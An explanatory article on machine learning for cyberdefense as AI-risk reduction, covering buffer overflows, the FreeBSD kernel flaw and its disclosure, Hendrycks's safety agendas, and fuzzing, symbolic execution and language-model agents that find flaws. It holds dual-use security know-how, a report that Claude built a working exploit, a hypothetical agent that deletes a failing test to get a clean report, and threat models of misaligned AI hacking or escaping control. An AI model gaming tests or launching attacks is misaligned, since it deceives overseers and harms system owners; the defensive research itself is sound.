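# Machine learning for cyberdefense as a way to reduce risk from AI

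## Background: software flaws, patches and intrusions

Cyberdefense means protecting computers, networks and their data from people who try to use them without permission. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand, can help with tasks such as finding and repairing mistakes in software and noticing intruders. Since 2021, some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have argued that this work is part of their field too.

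### A message that is too long

A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory that a program sets aside to hold data temporarily. Suppose a program copies a message from the network into a buffer without checking the message's length. If the message is longer than the buffer, the excess overwrites whatever the program keeps in the neighboring memory. This mistake is common enough to have its own entry, *CWE-120*, in a public catalog of software weaknesses that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. One sample program in the entry prompts the user for a last name and stores it in a space for 20 characters, so a 24-character name overflows it.

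Usually the program just crashes. But the neighboring memory may hold the address of the instructions the computer will run next, and a sender who carefully overwrites that address can make the machine run the sender's instructions instead. MITRE lists both outcomes and notes that an attacker who can run code this way can often subvert any other security service on the machine.

The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. The definition includes configuration because a program with no errors in its code can still arrive with an unsafe default setting. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organizations that register flaws should normally count such settings as vulnerabilities. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability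 to gain something, such as control of the machine. In the example, the exploit is the overlong message with carefully chosen contents. A cruder message that only crashes the program gains the sender little, but it shows that the flaw is real. Researchers call such an input a proof of vulnerability.

Several protections make it harder for an attacker to get from a crash to control. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into a program the machine can run, can place a known value beside the buffer and make the program stop if that value changes. An operating system can randomize where programs sit in memory so that an attacker cannot predict addresses, or refuse to run instructions from memory meant for data. According to MITRE, none of these is a complete solution. The known value catches only some overflows, and stopping the program may be all the attacker wanted. Randomization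 fails when a separate flaw reveals the addresses. Programmers can also choose a language that checks lengths automatically, but software written in such a language often relies on older components that do not.

The same mistake lay in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on many servers, from November 2008 until March 2026. It was in a routine that checks a signature on incoming messages as part of FreeBSD's network file sharing. According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the AI company Anthropic's report of the flaw, the routine wrote 32 bytes of its own into a 128-byte buffer and then copied in up to 400 bytes of the message, 304 more than the remaining space could hold. The routine ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker who exploited the overflow could control the whole machine. Only kernels with a particular optional module were at risk (FreeBSD, 2026). FreeBSD's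 advisory states in one paragraph that the attacker need not authenticate first, but in the next it attributes the danger to "an authenticated user". In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who wrote the fix, described the attacker as unauthenticated, which is the more serious case.

### From discovery to an installed patch

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. After someone notices a flaw, several people, rarely from the same organization, have to act before a patch protects a given computer. CERT/CC, an American center that has coordinated such work since 1988, divides the process into six steps in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The table applies those steps to the FreeBSD flaw.

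| Step | The FreeBSD flaw, 2026 | What an attacker can do before the step is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic finds it with the company's AI model Claude, by March 19 | Find the flaw first and use it while nobody suspects it exists |
| Reporting | Carlini writes to FreeBSD on March 19 | Find it independently, or steal the finder's notes |
| Validation and prioritization | FreeBSD acknowledges the report the same day | Exploit a real flaw that is waiting in a queue |
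| Remediation | A developer writes the fix on March 24 | Go on exploiting it, or spot the fix in public code before the announcement |
| Public awareness | FreeBSD publishes patches and an advisory on March 26 | Exploit it against operators who do not yet know that they need to act |
| Deployment | Each operator updates and restarts, at a time of their own choosing | Study the patch and attack every machine that still runs the old version |

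People find flaws by reading code and with automated tools. Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail, while symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to each part of the program. A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know of it, and during that time no patch exists. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks, uses a stricter definition and counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. The FreeBSD flaw had been a zero-day for more than seventeen years by the first definition, but by Google's it was one only if someone attacked with it before March 26.

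Carlini told FreeBSD about the flaw before telling the public. This is called coordinated disclosure: the finder informs the maintainers privately and publishes after they have had time to fix the problem. The reason, according to CERT/CC, is that announcing a flaw without a remedy gives attackers an advantage until a remedy arrives. The maintainers then triage the report, which means deciding whether it is right and how urgent it is. Carlini made this easier by reproducing the attack on a fresh machine, and wrote that a language model had found the bug but a human had validated it. The report that Anthropic later published also expresses unease, because such an obvious mistake in such an exposed place seemed like something somebody would have caught.

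A public record lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name. The standard identifier is a CVE number, from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a program started in 1999 and maintained by MITRE with US government sponsorship. Many software makers, including FreeBSD, can assign numbers for their own products. FreeBSD reserved CVE-2026-4747 on March 24, which fixed the name without revealing details, and published the record two days later (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-4747*, 2026). Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database, which the standards agency NIST runs, then add a severity score, a type of weakness and a list of affected products to many of the records (NIST, *CVEs and the NVD Process*).

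More than 100,000 CVE records appeared in 2026 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The total is a poor measure of how much faulty software exists because organizations differ widely in what they report (Epoch AI, 2026). The developers of Linux, for instance, gained authority to assign CVE numbers in February 2024 and then registered thousands of bug fixes.

A patch can be very small. Carlini had suggested enlarging the buffer to hold the longest possible message, but markj instead added a length check before the copy. Either change removes the flaw but also reveals it, because anyone who compares the old and new versions can see which routine changed and what the programmer had forgotten. Three days after the advisory, the security company Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for the flaw. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), Claude had a working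 one the same afternoon, after about four hours of work. NIST's database entry for the flaw, *CVE-2026-4747*, now links to both FreeBSD's advisory and the exploit, so attackers and defenders can both download the exploit.

An n-day is a flaw that the maintainers have patched and published but that many machines still have. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the findings of the company's threat researchers, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The same researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the increase more to fast attacks with selected high-risk exploits than to a large number of new zero-days.

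If the finder of a flaw keeps it secret without setting a deadline, the maintainer can leave it open indefinitely while other people discover it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero publishes the details 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists, or after 7 days if it finds that someone is already using the flaw to attack users. It plans to cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

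Project Zero no longer delays publishing details in this way. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details protects nobody and creates a false sense of secrecy. The FreeBSD case fits this argument, since Calif had its exploit on March 29 and Anthropic held back its full report until June 2. But this is only one case, and the people at Calif knew what to ask for, so a delay may still hinder less skilled attackers.

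The last step, installing the fix, depends on the people who run the computers. FreeBSD offered no workaround for machines with the module loaded. Operators had to download the update, install it and restart, and restarting a file server interrupts everyone who uses it. Silvanovich uses the term "patch gap" for the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user. FreeBSD's developers released their fix within a week of the report, but the gap on each server lasted until its operator installed the update.

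### Attackers and defenders

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can try to get into it or affect it. For a FreeBSD server, these include the file-sharing service, the login page, the staff who open email attachments and the mechanism that fetches updates. Operators can shrink the surface by switching off what they do not need. A FreeBSD machine without the optional module was safe from the kernel flaw even before anyone knew about it. Defensive tools can also enlarge the surface. Analysts at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warn that defenses built on machine learning create new dependencies on shared tools, services and data, which attackers can target.

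An attacker usually has the advantage of needing only one flaw. FreeBSD's developers had to get every routine that a stranger's message could reach right, and one mistake in 2008 was enough to expose the machine. Defenders have some advantages too. They have the source code, the human-readable text of the program, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. They also have the right to change it, and adding a single length check disables every exploit that relies on its absence, on every machine that installs the patch. Finally, they have logs, the records that computers keep of connections, logins and errors, while an outside attacker has to guess at much of what is happening on the defenders' systems.

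In practice, different people hold these advantages. FreeBSD's developers control the code, but the operators of each server have its logs and decide when to update. Since FreeBSD publishes its source code, attackers can read it as easily as the maintainers can.

Intrusion detection uses logs of network or computer activity to recognize that someone has broken in or is trying to. To catch an attack on the buffer flaw, a detector might look for messages far longer than ordinary users send, a server that restarts without explanation, or an administrator who logs in from an unfamiliar place. All of these also happen for innocent reasons, so detectors raise false alarms. Detection helps most when the intruder still has work to do after getting in. MITRE therefore advises operators to run each program with as few privileges as it needs, so that control of one program does not bring control of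 the rest. This precaution does little against a flaw in the kernel, which is not subject to such restrictions.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. An attacker might persuade the maintainers to accept a change that removes a length check, or break into the server that distributes updates, instead of looking for an existing flaw. Users who install updates promptly are then the first victims. FreeBSD asks those who apply the patch by hand to verify a cryptographic signature first, which would reveal whether someone had replaced the file in transit. The signature does not help if the maintainers unknowingly approved the malicious change. The CVE system was built mainly for honest mistakes and fits these attacks loosely. The CVE Program's rules allow numbering authorities to treat a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability,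 but do not require it.

### Language model agents and misaligned AI

A language model is a machine learning system trained on large amounts of text, including program code, to predict what comes next. It consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A language model agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and access to tools such as a compiler and a debugger, which shows the inside of another program as it runs. The model writes a command, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. An agent given the buffer flaw could read the routine, write a long message, run the program on it, examine the crash and revise the message. Claude did its work for Calif as this kind of agent. The human was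 away from the keyboard for much of the time, and Claude produced two exploits that used different strategies and worked on the first try.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses "alignment" for the problem of steering machine learning systems. Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop a program from crashing on long messages. If the agent adds the length check in the wrong place, it has made an error. But if it deletes the test that detects the crash, and does the same sort of thing whenever a test fails, it is misaligned, because it is pursuing a clean test report instead of a sound program. The term does not imply consciousness or malice. When an agent writes an exploit because a criminal asked for one, researchers call it misuse rather than misalignment,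 since the user got what the user intended.

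## Why safety researchers proposed cyberdefense as safety work

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, sorts research on safe machine learning into four areas: robustness (withstanding unusual events and hostile inputs), monitoring (noticing hazards), alignment, and systemic safety, which covers the system's surroundings. A footnote compares these areas to ways of preventing falls on a wet floor, where a warning sign belongs to monitoring and a fan that dries the floor belongs to systemic safety. Cyberdefense, even a fix as small as adding a length check to a file server, also belongs to systemic safety, because AI systems run on ordinary machines alongside ordinary software, and whoever controls the machine can interfere with even a well-designed model.

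In a commentary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, Hendrycks explained that the 2021 paper only hinted at existential risk because it was written for machine learning researchers. Existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently curtails humanity's potential. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a forum post by Hendrycks and a co-author, restates the case with existential risk as the main concern. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a shorter version.

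### Four routes to harm

These texts describe four ways insecure computers could lead to disaster through AI, often in a single paragraph. Separating them helps because each depends on different premises, and a defense against one may do nothing about another.

**Hijacking.** An attacker can take over a well-behaved AI system through the software around it. Suppose an agent that operates a power company's switches keeps its instructions on a server with the FreeBSD flaw. An intruder who controls the kernel can rewrite those instructions without changing the model. According to the 2022 post, alignment matters very little if other people or AI systems can hack the aligned system. Better defense lowers this risk only if the AI was trustworthy to begin with, it has enough authority to do serious damage, and the attacker needs a software flaw to take it over. An attacker doesn't need one if they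 have an employee's password or can fool the model with a cleverly worded document.

Cyberdefense could reduce risk from AI by preventing the theft of dangerous models. The 2021 paper notes only that some systems may be "unsuitable for proliferation" and will need secure computers, but in the commentary Hendrycks suggests that the spread of powerful models could be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. A stolen model can be copied like any other file, whereas every warhead takes material and labor to build. Defense against theft helps only under three conditions. The developer must want to keep the model private rather than let anyone download its weights. The thief must have no easy way to build or obtain an equivalent model. And the model must be more dangerous in the thief's hands than in the developer's, for example because it is easy to use for destructive ends. Hendrycks and Mazeika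 state this last condition explicitly.

The argument with the most steps concerns war. Machine learning could make attacks on computers faster, stealthier and available to people without special skills, and such attacks can damage power grids and other infrastructure. According to both 2022 texts, large automated attacks could cause political turmoil and then conflict between great powers, whose governments would look for devastating new weapons, including AI weapons. Better defenses are meant to prevent this by making cyberwarfare less attractive. The argument fails if any step fails. If there were four steps, each with an even chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold one time in sixteen. Stronger defenses must also discourage attacks overall, but a well-defended country might attack more freely because it had less to fear from retaliation. Preventing blackouts would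 be worthwhile even if the later steps failed, but as ordinary public safety rather than as a way to reduce risk from AI.

A misaligned AI could carry out cyberattacks itself, whereas the other routes need or at least allow for a human attacker. The 2022 post argues that cyberattacks would be among the fastest and most powerful ways for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to influence the world. Hardened computers would constrain a misaligned AI only if it had to break in, and it may not have to if its users have already given it passwords and permissions. The defenses must also hold against an attacker that may be more capable than the people and programs that built them. If AI systems write the patches, those systems must not share the intruder's aims.

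*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the first three routes, but not the fourth, as reasons for cyberdefense. Its mapping of research areas to dangers links cyberdefense only to the use of AI as a weapon, although elsewhere it lists "AIs that hack" among the ways things could go wrong. Its main addition is a general account of why imperfect defenses are worth having. Removing a vulnerability makes attacks harder, so adversaries are less likely to attack and the attacks they do make are weaker. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this could hold even for very powerful AI adversaries. They are writing about flaws in machine learning models, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary software as long as attackers do not find new flaws more easily than defenders remove old ones.

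### The proposed tools and the "clearly defensive" rule

In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training models to recognize intruders and people impersonating legitimate users. Other models could check compiled programs for disguised malicious code, or learn how a program normally behaves and flag network traffic it should not be sending. The researchers also propose predicting the next phase of an attack in progress. They would judge these warnings by how early they come, what share are right (precision), what share of real attacks they catch (recall) and how well they explain the danger. Models could also search source code for vulnerabilities, and since models were beginning to write code, future ones might fix the flaws they found. The 2022 post adds the design of firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network.

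Both agendas ask researchers to keep to work that is "clearly defensive". The post's example is building detectors rather than automated penetration testers. A penetration tester is someone an organization hires to break into its systems and report how. A criminal could take a program that does this job and point it at a different target. A detector only raises alarms, so an attacker who obtains a copy can practice evading it, which is a real drawback, but can't use it to break into a system.

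Security researchers have long studied attacks to improve defenses, so the rule needed a justification. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that attack research might become less useful for defense. If attackers gained many options that took almost no effort, while each defense still took work, publishing a new attack would help attackers more than defenders. They cited attacks on machine learning models, in which small changes to an input can cause large errors and which defenders have struggled to counter.

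The rule fits some of the paper's own proposals badly. A program that finds vulnerabilities shows its user where to attack, and a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. One defense of these proposals is that finding a flaw differs from building an exploit, a distinction made in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. An attacker must do both, and a tool that only finds flaws helps with just the first. But that gives little protection when building the exploit is quick, as it was for Claude in the FreeBSD case.

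The post also discusses whether each research area would speed up AI progress in general, a side effect it calls a capabilities externality. According to the post, cyberdefense research would have little of this effect because most of the work is engineering that applies existing models. The post adds that general AI progress should help cyberdefense, since models that reason better and can read longer texts should be better at analyzing code. It does not mention that the same improvements would also help attackers.

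### The 2022 ratings

Hendrycks and the post's co-author rated each research area from one to three dots for importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little research others are doing) and tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). The table gives the ratings for cyberdefense. Its third column comes from the 2021 paper, which defines the dots more precisely than the post does.

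| Factor | Rating | What that many dots meant in 2021 | Reason given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 2 of 3 | Progress directly reduces risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Powerful systems should not reach reckless people, but such people may develop their own |
| Neglectedness | 3 of 3 | Leading machine learning conferences consistently publish few papers on the problem | Security researchers lack computing power |
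| Tractability | 3 of 3 | A large effort would be very fruitful, and some gains are easy | The work applies machine learning and may need no new fundamental research |

The reason given for the importance rating applies only to theft, not to hijacking or to an AI that hacks. The neglectedness rating measures attention from machine learning researchers, so the problem could be rated neglected even though a large security industry already sold detection software. A shortage of computing power is also an odd reason for the neglectedness rating, because it might explain why existing researchers were making slow progress but not why there were so few of them.

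### Criticisms printed in the post

The post ends its entry on cyberdefense with four criticisms. It says that listing them does not imply agreement, but it does not answer them. The best replies come from the authors' other work and from later events.

The mildest objection is that funders should explore the area before making large commitments. This was reasonable advice in 2022, when even its proponents called the threat of automated attacks speculative. The argument for moving sooner is that security is cheaper to build in than to add later. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of early internet protocols, whose designers paid little attention to security and left their successors with continuing costs. This example supports early work on securing the computers that will hold powerful models, but it does not show that machine learning is the best way to do so. Small trials could have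 helped settle that question.

Another objection is that funding does harm unless it strongly discourages "gain-of-function" work on attacks, a term from virology for experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. The agendas' rule about clearly defensive tools addresses this objection well for detectors. For vulnerability finders, the better reply now is that commercial models have gained attack skills from general training, so a safety funder does not prevent those skills by refusing to pay for them. But a published method for turning a model's skills into reliable break-ins can still help people who could not have worked it out alone.

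Preventing the theft of an AI system can reduce risk even if the system is about equally safe whoever holds it, because theft increases the number of holders. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with the system. The yearly risk is then 1 percent with one holder and nearly 10 percent with ten. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a related point when they write that a single irrational or malevolent actor is enough to cause harm on a massive scale, even if researchers have solved alignment. This weakens the charge of realpolitik, which is that cyberdefense merely keeps AI in the hands of one's own side. The charge assumes that a system is about equally safe or unsafe whoever holds it, since it hardly matters who owns a misaligned AI that would escape anyone's control. (The post has "unlikely to be roughly equally safe", but the argument only makes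 sense with "likely".) The objection holds only if the first holder is almost certain to cause the catastrophe anyway, or if nobody could.

The last and most serious criticism is that, although particular AI models may need protection, better security in general is not useful, because a third world war would be unlikely to destroy humanity if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk. This critic overlooks part of the argument from conflict, which also concerns the new weapons that governments develop under pressure. The critic also overlooks how much software AI companies share with everyone else. A patch to a common operating system protects a developer's servers along with a hospital's. Even so, the critic is probably right about priorities. Someone who mainly fears the theft of a model will get more from securing the few companies that hold such models than from fixing software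 everywhere. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, another research agenda, takes this targeted approach and rates highly the work of building more reliable AI defenses for a short list of sites, such as biosecurity monitoring facilities and the supply chain for advanced chips. The case for general security is strongest against a misaligned AI that could use any poorly defended computer.

### What has changed since 2022

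Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the 2021 agenda, now studies what AI models can do in both attack and defense. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a general-purpose Anthropic model that was unusually good at computer security. Shortly before, Carlini had shown in a conference talk that an earlier model could find and exploit flaws in popular open-source projects (Risky Business, *Feature Interview*, 2026).

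In these agendas, safety researchers hoped to build defensive tools without building offensive ones. The 2021 paper warned that hacking would become much easier if someone could fine-tune a leading model for it, meaning train it further on that task. But according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work. Its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which made the model much better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

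A rule about which tools to build cannot separate defense from attack when one model does both. Anthropic instead restricted access to such a model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that its ability to combine flaws into complete attacks was a main reason for withholding it from general release. The company first offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could patch their software before that model or a similar one became widely available. The arrangement was defensive because Anthropic chose the users and gave them a head start, which lasts only until others have comparable models. The original rule still works for tools such as intrusion detectors, which do not need the ability to write exploits.

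The neglectedness rating is also out of date. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to organizations that maintain open-source software. Participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organizations. Computing power may also no longer be the main constraint. Mythos Preview had found thousands of bugs when it was announced, and 99 percent were still unpatched, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Some of that backlog was unavoidable so soon after discovery, but it shows that people could not repair flaws as quickly as the model found them.

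Parts of the field may still be short of people. Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* is a personal assessment based on a fairly brief investigation at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization. It lists four neglected problems: keeping models secret and free from tampering, controlling who may use dangerous abilities, verifying how people use computing hardware, and working safely with AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Most of these directly concern theft, hijacking or misaligned AI, and none is about finding flaws in the world's software in general.

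## How machines find vulnerabilities

The 2021 agenda proposed training models to search source code for flaws. Engineers already had two automated methods, fuzzing and symbolic execution, and they can now also use language model agents. A small example program shows how the methods differ. It reads a message from the network and looks at the first four bytes, each of which is a number from 0 to 255 that can stand for a letter. If they spell OPEN, the program copies the rest of the message into a 128-byte buffer without checking its length. Otherwise, it rejects the message. To prove the flaw exists, a machine has to produce a message with OPEN followed by more than 128 bytes.

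### Fuzzing

A fuzzer starts from a seed, an ordinary input such as a recorded message. It mutates the seed by changing, deleting or repeating some of the bytes, and runs the program on the result. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the program under test also records which parts of its code each input reaches. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. It discards most of the others. The fuzzer can therefore reach code deep inside a program without a description of the input format.

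Some memory errors don't crash the program. A message with 129 bytes after OPEN overwrites a single neighboring byte, and the program may keep running. Engineers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that checks for errors such as forbidden memory accesses and reports where they happened. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) concludes that sanitizers can make fuzzers significantly more effective. But each sanitizer detects only certain errors, so a fuzzer can trigger a flaw and miss it if the program was built with the wrong one.

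The fuzzer's guidance doesn't help it pass the four-byte check. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a message beginning with OPEX fails at the same point as one beginning with ZZZZ. Neither reaches new code, so the fuzzer gets no signal that OPEX is closer. It has to guess at random, which takes 2³² tries on average (about 4.3 billion), or roughly five days at 10,000 runs a second. At the same rate, an eight-byte check would take about 58 million years.

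*Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) describes one workaround, which is to split the comparison into single bytes when compiling the program. A message starting with OPEX then passes one more comparison than one starting with OPZZ, so the fuzzer keeps the OPEX message. Each byte takes about 256 guesses on average, so the whole check takes about a thousand, plus some wasted on changing other parts of the message. A seed that already begins with OPEN avoids the problem.

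Coverage doesn't help find some flaws that depend on timing. One such flaw was in the part of the Linux kernel that combines several network connections into one. To send a packet over all of them, the kernel made a copy for each connection except the last, which got the original, and then released the original's memory. If another task added a connection at exactly the wrong moment, the kernel treated a second connection as the last and used the released memory again. A fuzzer could run the code for sending packets and the code for adding connections many times and detect nothing new until the two overlapped in this way. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026, although Google fuzzes the Linux kernel continuously.

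### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution treats the input bytes as unknowns, follows a path through the program, and records the condition for taking each branch. On the path to the faulty copy, the four bytes must equal 79, 80, 69 and 78, the codes for O, P, E and N, and the message must be longer than 132 bytes. *Benchmarking Symbolic Execution Using Constraint Problems* (2020) calls these combined requirements the path condition. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, then finds an input that meets the path condition.

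In the example, the solver finds the answer almost immediately. It would also find the answer if the program multiplied the four-byte number by three and added seven before comparing it, because it can work backward through simple arithmetic. If a path requires a number to be both below zero and above one, the solver can show that no input will ever take that path, whereas a fuzzer can only fail to find such an input.

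The difficulty is the number of paths. A program that examines 40 characters in turn and handles letters differently from digits has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, more than a trillion. According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), loops and function calls are the main reasons the number of paths grows, and a loop whose length depends on the input may produce infinitely many branches.

Solving the conditions also takes a lot of computation, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) calls it the primary bottleneck. A common compromise it describes is concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input and works out the symbolic conditions along that run. This makes larger programs manageable, but they can still have too many paths to explore.

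### Language model agents

A language model given the example's source code can identify the comparison with OPEN and the missing length check on the copy. An agent built on the model can then run the program with the message OPEN followed by 200 letters, and revise the message if nothing happens.

Bajaj and colleagues used agents of this kind on operating systems, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications. The agents first study the target's structure and decide which parts and which kinds of flaw to focus on. They then propose specific flaws and test each one, usually by running an input. The researchers found this worked better than asking a model to find vulnerabilities in a single step.

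A model that reads code can also compare what the code does with what the programmer meant it to do. In XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, a comment described reusing a block of memory if it was large enough, but the check below reused the block only if it was too small or just large enough. The mistake shipped in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026, and any program on the machine could trigger it. Bajaj and colleagues think a fuzzer would have struggled to find it, because the fuzzer would have had to vary the buffer sizes and the incoming network messages together.

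Long, exact calculations are harder for a language model. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 63 flaws from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that ended in 2025. In the paper's tests, fuzzing alone could trigger 34. Contest systems that used language models reached some of the others by working out complicated file formats, text encodings and compressed data. But neither approach reached a flaw that required encrypting data and converting it to text, because the models' errors accumulated from step to step.

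An agent can sometimes avoid such errors by writing a program to do the calculation. Suppose the example compared a cryptographic hash of the four bytes (a scrambled value designed to be hard to reverse) instead of the bytes themselves. The model could no longer read the answer in the code, and a solver would probably get stuck. But the agent could write a short program to hash all 4.3 billion possible values, which would take about seven minutes at ten million a second.

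Agents can use fuzzers as tools in the same way. To find the Linux timing flaw, an agent identified the functions on both sides of the collision and directed a fuzzer to focus on them. It then worked out the cause from the crash report and wrote a proof, which took several hours and many failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 spent two days stuck on one of the kernel's protections, so turning the proof into an exploit still needed a human expert. Bajaj and colleagues contrast this with an AI-written exploit for FreeBSD, which by default lacks two of the protections that made Linux difficult. Opus 4.6 is an older model, so its difficulties are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

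### OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep

To fuzz a software library, someone first has to write a fuzz target, a small program that passes generated input to the functions under test. The fuzzer can't find flaws in code that no target reaches, however long it runs. In 2023, Google began using language models to write targets for OSS-Fuzz, its service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016. At first the models drafted targets and fixed compilation errors. By late 2024, according to Google (2024), they also ran the targets, corrected mistakes in them and investigated the crashes.

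The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The targets also exposed 26 vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. This is a small number beside the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had already helped to fix, but the affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. In another project, cJSON, a human-written target already exercised the function that contained the flaw, so running every line of a function does not show that it is free of flaws. By July 2026, OSS-Fuzz had reported tens of thousands of bugs, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

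Big Sleep, an agent from Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, searches code directly, whereas the model in OSS-Fuzz prepares work for a fuzzer. Google Project Zero (2024) describes Big Sleep's first real find, in the database engine SQLite. To give the agent a definite place to start, the team showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked whether similar mistakes remained elsewhere.

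The agent started with a vague hypothesis that SQLite mishandled certain conditions in a search. It adapted an existing test, which failed because it needed a missing module. The agent then looked for a built-in feature to use instead, and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. SQLite uses the value −1 to refer to a special row identifier. One function subtracted 1 from that value and used the result, −2, as a position in a seven-item list, so the program wrote to memory just before the list. The agent explained the flaw clearly only after the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

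The Project Zero team then tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing. The fuzzer did not find it in 150 hours of processor time, even though its starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. But it was a general fuzzer, poorly suited to database queries, and the team thought one built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

In July 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google credits the discovery to intelligence about the attackers as well as to the agent. Big Sleep's first public batch of 20 vulnerabilities followed in August and included flaws in the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. In an account quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in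 OpenSSL*, AISLE, which builds a competing system, found all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026.

By mid-2026 Google was using models throughout the development of its Chrome browser. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) describes an agent system built on Gemini models. A second "critic" agent reviews the findings, using developers' notes about which parts of the browser should trust each other. Big Sleep and another tool, CodeMender, also check new changes every 24 hours, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Two successive versions of Chrome contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek reported that the year's total had passed 1,800 by late July. These totals cover all security fixes, including those for flaws that outside researchers reported. Google still considers fuzzing especially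 effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had experimented with having older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code and point out possible flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to use widely. Early in 2026, Anthropic scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in version 148, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla then built its own agent system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure.

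Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system that runs many temporary virtual machines at once, each with an agent assigned to one file. Each agent is essentially told that its part of the code contains a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test case. This could easily encourage a model to invent a flaw, since plenty of files contain no serious ones, so the agent must also run its test case and show that the flaw is real. The rest of the system removes duplicates and passes the findings to engineers, who assess and fix them.

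Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Mozilla's engineers were able to put it into their existing system. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found.

| Mozilla's rating | Flaws found with Mythos Preview | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw |
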